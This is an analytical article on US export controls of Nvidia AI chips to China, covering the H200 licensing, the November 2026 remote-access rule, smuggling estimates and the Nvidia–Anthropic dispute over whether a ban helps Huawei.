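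In December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and it has more and faster memory than either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) described the move as part of the trade talks with China and reported that the government would take 25% of the revenue. Amodei attacked this decision at Davos.

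BIS formalized the permission in a January 2026 rule. It had previously reviewed license applications for such sales with a presumption of denial. Under the new rule, exporters still need licenses, but BIS reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets extra security requirements.

The government's 25% also took a different form from the H20 arrangement. Licensed H200s, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia, must be inspected in the United States before they go to China, and they incur a 25% import tariff when they arrive in the United States. The Constitution does not forbid import duties, so the tariff is probably on firmer legal ground than a share of export revenue. Nvidia has paid the tariff itself because, it told shareholders, it could not pass any of the cost on to Chinese customers.

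BIS granted the first H200 license in February. By May 11, 2026, it had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million the two companies had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these numbers in November, and Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported them. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has linked all four companies to the Chinese military.

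These numbers were large by Amodei's measure, which put the start of the danger in the millions of chips. Requests were well into the millions and approvals were not far short of one million, but deliveries were much smaller.

In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue, or less than $890 million. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for H200s it did not expect to sell. Sales rose in the next quarter, which ended on October 25. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter.

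On November 17, Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why Nvidia had stopped shipping them or whether the halt was permanent.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Without a license until April 2025; since July 2025, Washington has been willing to license sales | Since January 2026, with case-by-case review |
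| Licensed | From August 2025, for some Chinese customers | 879,868 chips by May 11, 2026, including AMD's comparable chip |
| Delivered | About $60 million worth under the licenses | Less than $890 million in the quarter to July 26, 2026; $2.4 billion in the next quarter, including any other licensed Hopper chips; shipments then stopped |

Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the table. At $20,000 a chip, the average implied by the reports about DeepSeek's stock, that many chips would cost $12 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales to China, and a higher price would widen the gap. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips, since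 the company keeps many of its products in Hong Kong warehouses. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already reached China under that law, but AI companies on the mainland could not use them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

None of these decisions covered Chinese companies renting chips in other countries. BIS addressed these rentals in November 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese firms. BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on November 15 and stated, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule took effect when the government published it on November 19. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

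The rule controls the chips but not the act of renting them. A company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H100s at 15,824 each. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings.

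Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. It formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan to sort most of the world into three tiers of access to chips. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan.

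The rule enacts much of the crackdown on remote access that Amodei had called for in September, and it had some immediate effect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that data-center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects.

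The new control contrasts oddly with the H200 policy. BIS had approved 75,000 H200-class chips for Alibaba, but a data center in Malaysia that serves Alibaba with the equivalent of 760 H100s now falls under the control. The two policies are easier to reconcile if the aim is to keep China a generation behind, because a data center abroad can offer Nvidia's newest chips, which the company may not sell to China, while the H200 is older. Bessent took roughly this position on November 20, when he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed," and saw no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips to China.

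### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. In early December 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed two bills as still pending. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet. An earlier proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to use tracking technology or inspections to verify that their products stay in the locations specified in the license.

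The Remote Access Security Act would overlap with the November rule, which applies when someone ships or transfers a chip and so has little effect on chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The bill could close that gap because it would cover remote access itself. Nvidia warned its shareholders that the bill might prohibit cloud services for any company whose ultimate parent is in China. Neither this bill nor the MATCH Act would ban H20 sales, so the administration would still decide whether to license them.

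## Nvidia's objections and the evidence on them

Nvidia has argued with Anthropic about chip controls since the spring of 2025. It first mocked Anthropic's stories about smuggling, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that smuggling was happening. Huang still argues that keeping American chips out of China helps Huawei. The two companies have also questioned each other's motives.

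### Baby bumps and live lobsters

On April 30, 2025, Anthropic published *Securing America's compute advantage*, a post urging the government to keep and tighten the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had gotten around export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters." (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia makes for video games and AI.) Nvidia answered that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

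Both stories come from press reports, which can be found through the footnotes to Anthropic's formal submission, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In December 2022, WCCF Tech described a woman who faked a pregnancy to get more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors past Chinese customs. The controls on AI chips never covered these processors, which are made for ordinary personal computers, so Anthropic was wrong to use her as an example of someone circumventing the controls. She may have been avoiding import duty.

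The lobster story comes from a November 2023 PC Magazine report about Hong Kong drivers who smuggled Nvidia GPUs alongside lobsters. Anthropic did not specify the GPU model. Nvidia made many graphics cards that it could legally sell in China, so without the model, the case is weak evidence about AI chips. Nvidia was wrong to dismiss the stories as tall tales, but it had a point about size, since a server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kilograms and can't be hidden under a dress.

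The submission also listed bigger cases, and prosecutors and analysts have since added others.

| Case | Goods | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean company, 2020–2023 | 53,000 chips | $12 million | Press report cited by Anthropic |
| Singapore, 2025 | Servers with Nvidia chips | $390 million | Prosecutors' allegations |
| Supermicro, reported by Anthropic in May 2026 | Servers with advanced US chips | $2.5 billion | Federal charges |
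| Trade through Southeast Asia, 2026 | Mostly AI servers, judging by price | At least about $11 billion | Estimate by SemiAnalysis |

The South Korean case is weaker evidence of AI chip smuggling than it sounds. Anthropic called it a "major smuggling operation" in banned American chips, but $12 million for 53,000 chips is about $226 each. That is roughly 1% of the $20,000 average implied for DeepSeek's chips, so few of the smuggled chips can have been AI chips of the kind at issue. The operation also began two years before the United States first restricted AI chips.

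### Whether $10 billion of chips can be hidden

Amodei's case for export controls depends partly on his claim that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion.

The charges over Supermicro, an American server maker, involve a sum between Amodei's two figures. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that federal prosecutors had accused a co-founder of the company and two other people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If prosecutors prove the charges, a single scheme handled two and a half times the amount Amodei thought could stay hidden, although investigators eventually found it.

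The estimate from SemiAnalysis is larger and less direct. Nanos and colleagues compared Taiwan's records of server exports with China's records of server imports. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and an import from Taiwan in China's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

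That gap shows that servers take indirect routes, which is not illegal in itself. The trade category also includes general-purpose servers that anyone may sell to China. But the price points to AI chips. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis puts the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for the year. It also says that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips.

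These numbers could be off by a good deal. SemiAnalysis inferred the contents of the servers from average prices, and it sells its more detailed data to subscribers. Some of the imports could be H200s that Nvidia sold with a license. Nvidia reported less than $3.3 billion of licensed sales to China between late April and late October 2026, so these would probably explain only part of the total, even after accounting for a finished server costing more than its chips. On the other hand, the $11 billion leaves out some re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source of smuggled chips.

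If the estimate is roughly right, Amodei was correct that $10 billion is hard to hide, since analysts found it in published customs data. But he assumed that a trade too large to hide could not continue, and it did. Chinese customs officers do not enforce American export rules, so importers have little reason to disguise AI servers on arrival. Someone in Washington or Southeast Asia still has to trace the shipments and stop them. In 2025, Anthropic had asked for more money for BIS to do that work, and the later evidence supports that request better than it supports Amodei's confidence that size alone would limit smuggling.

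### What Huang conceded

In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Two House committees questioned him under oath on December 1, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reported that he had seen accounts of smuggling and did not deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

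In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling." Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and built a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diversion. It said in November that the expanded program would cover more than 100,000 chips in data centers. That is far fewer than the 750,000 to 1 million that SemiAnalysis's figure implies are already in China, and smugglers are unlikely to agree to have their chips monitored.

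### Megaspeed and rented chips

Much of the congressional inquiry concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose dealings with Chinese customers led to the November 2026 rule on remote access. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had made from them, what checks it had done or why it had stopped selling. He had thought the company had "good operations." He referred many of these questions to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whom the committees planned to interview the next day.

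Huang's poor memory is a reason to ask for Nvidia's records, but it does not show where the chips went. He testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. The committees' summaries are also partly advocacy. When the chairmen released the full transcript on December 4, they accused Huang of "willful blindness" and called on Congress to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). In the same release, they noted that Huang agreed on the need to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules.

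On December 2, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that "no diversion has been established." The sentence refers to the House inquiry into Nvidia's safeguards. Huang's own Senate testimony the next day rules out reading it more broadly, as a finding that nobody smuggles AI chips to China. It remains unproven that Megaspeed in particular sent chips to China.

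Megaspeed could also have served Chinese customers without smuggling anything. Until the new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, it was generally legal for a company to place Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and rent them to a Chinese AI company. Politicians and companies often blur the distinction between smuggling and legal rental. In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and "remote access workarounds" together (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In its May paper, Anthropic likewise put smuggling and offshore data centers under the heading of "illicit and evasive" access, though it acknowledged that the law did not cover the data centers.

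A Chinese company can train a model as well on a rented chip as on a smuggled one, so the distinction matters little for Amodei's argument, although Washington can cut off access to rented chips later. But it matters a great deal for judging Nvidia, which had no legal duty to prevent a use that the government allowed. SemiAnalysis's $11 billion smuggling estimate excludes chips that Malaysian companies own and rent out remotely, so Chinese companies have access to more computing power than the estimate suggests.

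### Whether a ban helps Huawei

Huang's main objection is that, however well the controls work, Chinese companies that cannot buy AI chips from Nvidia will buy them from Huawei. He argues that Huawei can then use the revenue to improve its chips, Chinese programmers will write their software for those chips, and Huawei will eventually sell the chips and software together abroad. In his prepared remarks for the House committees on December 1, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G," the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. He had told investors in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and that the restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

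Anthropic uses 5G to argue the opposite. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that foreign suppliers had filled the gaps in China's 5G technology until Chinese companies were strong enough to push them out. On that account, selling Nvidia chips to China repeats the mistake. Huang expects Chinese buyers to become dependent on American technology, while Anthropic expects them to use it until they can replace it.

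Beijing's actions since 2025 fit Anthropic's account better. Huang's argument depends on a license from Washington reopening the Chinese market. Washington offered licenses for the H20 and then the H200, but the Chinese government held back most of the purchases. Huawei therefore has a protected market even when American policy allows Nvidia to compete. In July 2025, before most of this had happened, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* predicted that chip exports would not stop the Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance.

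Huang can reasonably answer that China bought H20s freely before April 2025. Anthropic's submission cites press reports that Nvidia shipped about 1 million of them there in 2024, for $12 billion, and that Chinese companies then ordered another 1.3 million for $16 billion. Beijing turned against the chip only after Washington had cut it off once and shown that it might do so again. An interrupted supply gives a government good reason to favor domestic suppliers. China had begun its big chip programs years earlier, so the ban did not create the wish for independence, but it may well have made Beijing more willing to accept the drawbacks. No one can know what China would have done if H20 sales had continued uninterrupted.

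Huang also worries about other countries, and told a House committee in 2025 that Huawei was already building data centers abroad. Anthropic reverses his substitution argument in the May 2026 paper, replying that if Chinese companies can run their models on American chips, Huawei needs to supply fewer of its own at home and can export more. This makes sense as long as Huawei is short of chips. Once it can make as many as it wants, American sales to China would no longer free any for export, and Huang's worry about lost customers would be more convincing.

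### How many chips Huawei can make

Anthropic's case depends on that shortage. It cited an analysis of the two companies' product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match those in a December 2025 article by Chris McGuire, a supporter of strict controls at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, so Anthropic and the think tank are not independent sources on Huawei's output. A speaker at a council briefing also said that China had no plans to match the quality of the H200 within two years.

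Anthropic had earlier given a much lower figure. In December 2025, Chhabra testified that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American designers' chips outnumbered Chinese ones "likely by two orders of magnitude," or about a hundred to one. Together, those ratios would give China 0.25% of American computing power. Five months later Anthropic was using 4% for Huawei against Nvidia, which at least came from a worked-out analysis but was 16 times higher. The comparisons cover different years, and Chhabra's included American chips from other designers, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

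Other evidence is less favorable to Anthropic. In its April 2025 submission, Anthropic said the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B, the share of chips made without defects, was 20% and had been flat since 2020. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40%. A higher yield means more usable chips from the same factories, though Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to produce in quantity.

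The comparison with the H20 is also closer than Anthropic's July 2025 statement suggests. According to the figures in Anthropic's own submission, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, more than five times the H20's 148 trillion. The H20 has modestly more memory bandwidth, at 4.0 TB per second against about 3.2 for the 910C, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic was right that no Chinese chip matched the H20 on this measure. But for a company serving many users with short texts, the 910C's extra computing power could be more useful than the H20's extra bandwidth. Huawei's main problem was having too few chips, as Anthropic acknowledged.

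Even so, 4% of Nvidia is a sizable business. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $197 billion in the two quarters to October 25, 2026. If Huawei could charge the same price for the same computing power, 4% of that would be nearly $8 billion in six months, or about $16 billion a year. That is more than Nvidia earned from H20s in China in 2024, and about a third of the $50 billion market Huang described. Huawei's output could also grow in 2027 while falling from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, if Nvidia's grew more than twice as fast.

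Both sides can therefore be right about Huawei. It makes far too few chips to replace those Chinese AI companies would buy from Nvidia, but it sells enough to fund better ones. Which matters more depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Amodei expects the critical period to end by 2030, long before he thinks Chinese chips will catch up, so he accepts a stronger Huawei later in return for fewer chips in China now. Huang treats AI as an industry that will be won over decades by whoever supplies the world's infrastructure. If AI takes longer to become decisive than Amodei expects, a ban would do more harm and less good.

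### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia accused Anthropic in May 2025 of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company." In June, Huang told reporters at VivaTech in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. That dispute was mainly about Amodei's warnings of job losses, not the H20.

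On the Big Technology podcast in July, Amodei called Huang's description an outrageous lie and said he had never claimed that only Anthropic should develop AI. He wanted a "race to the top," in which companies compete to set better safety standards and others copy them. In response, Nvidia accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture" against open-source AI, meaning rules that would favor established companies over developers who release their models for anyone to use.

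Amodei is right on the narrow point. In his January 2025 essay he expected several American companies to have the most powerful AI, and he has since asked for safety laws that would bind Anthropic as well. But he does want to keep Chinese companies from building it, and they compete with Anthropic by offering cheap models to customers around the world. Controls on China could also leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic noted in its April 2025 submission that a supply shortage was limiting the computing power available to American AI companies, including Anthropic itself.

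Nvidia's interest is more direct. It may lose a sale for every chip the government bars from China, and the H20 restriction cost it $4.5 billion in charges alone. It also benefits when many companies in many countries build AI, because they all need hardware. Huang argues for open models and for American infrastructure everywhere, both of which would also help Nvidia sell more chips.

In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia therefore gains if Anthropic does well, and Anthropic depends partly on Nvidia for its hardware. Amodei made his North Korea comparison at Davos two months later, so the deal evidently did not stop him from speaking out. He could still have a commercial motive, however, since a ban could help Anthropic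 against its Chinese rivals.

Each company would probably take its present position whether or not it was good for the United States. That is a reason to discount their assurances, but it doesn't settle how many chips Huawei can make or how many servers pass through Malaysia. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Huang's admission about smuggling is one, because it is an argument for the stricter enforcement that Nvidia had long treated as unnecessary. Another is Anthropic's concession in July 2025 that Huawei already sold chips with more raw computing power than the H20.

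Huang also conceded more on policy than the quarrel suggests. He wrote in his Senate statement that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, and Amodei would agree. They disagree about whether to sell China older and weaker chips, such as the H20.
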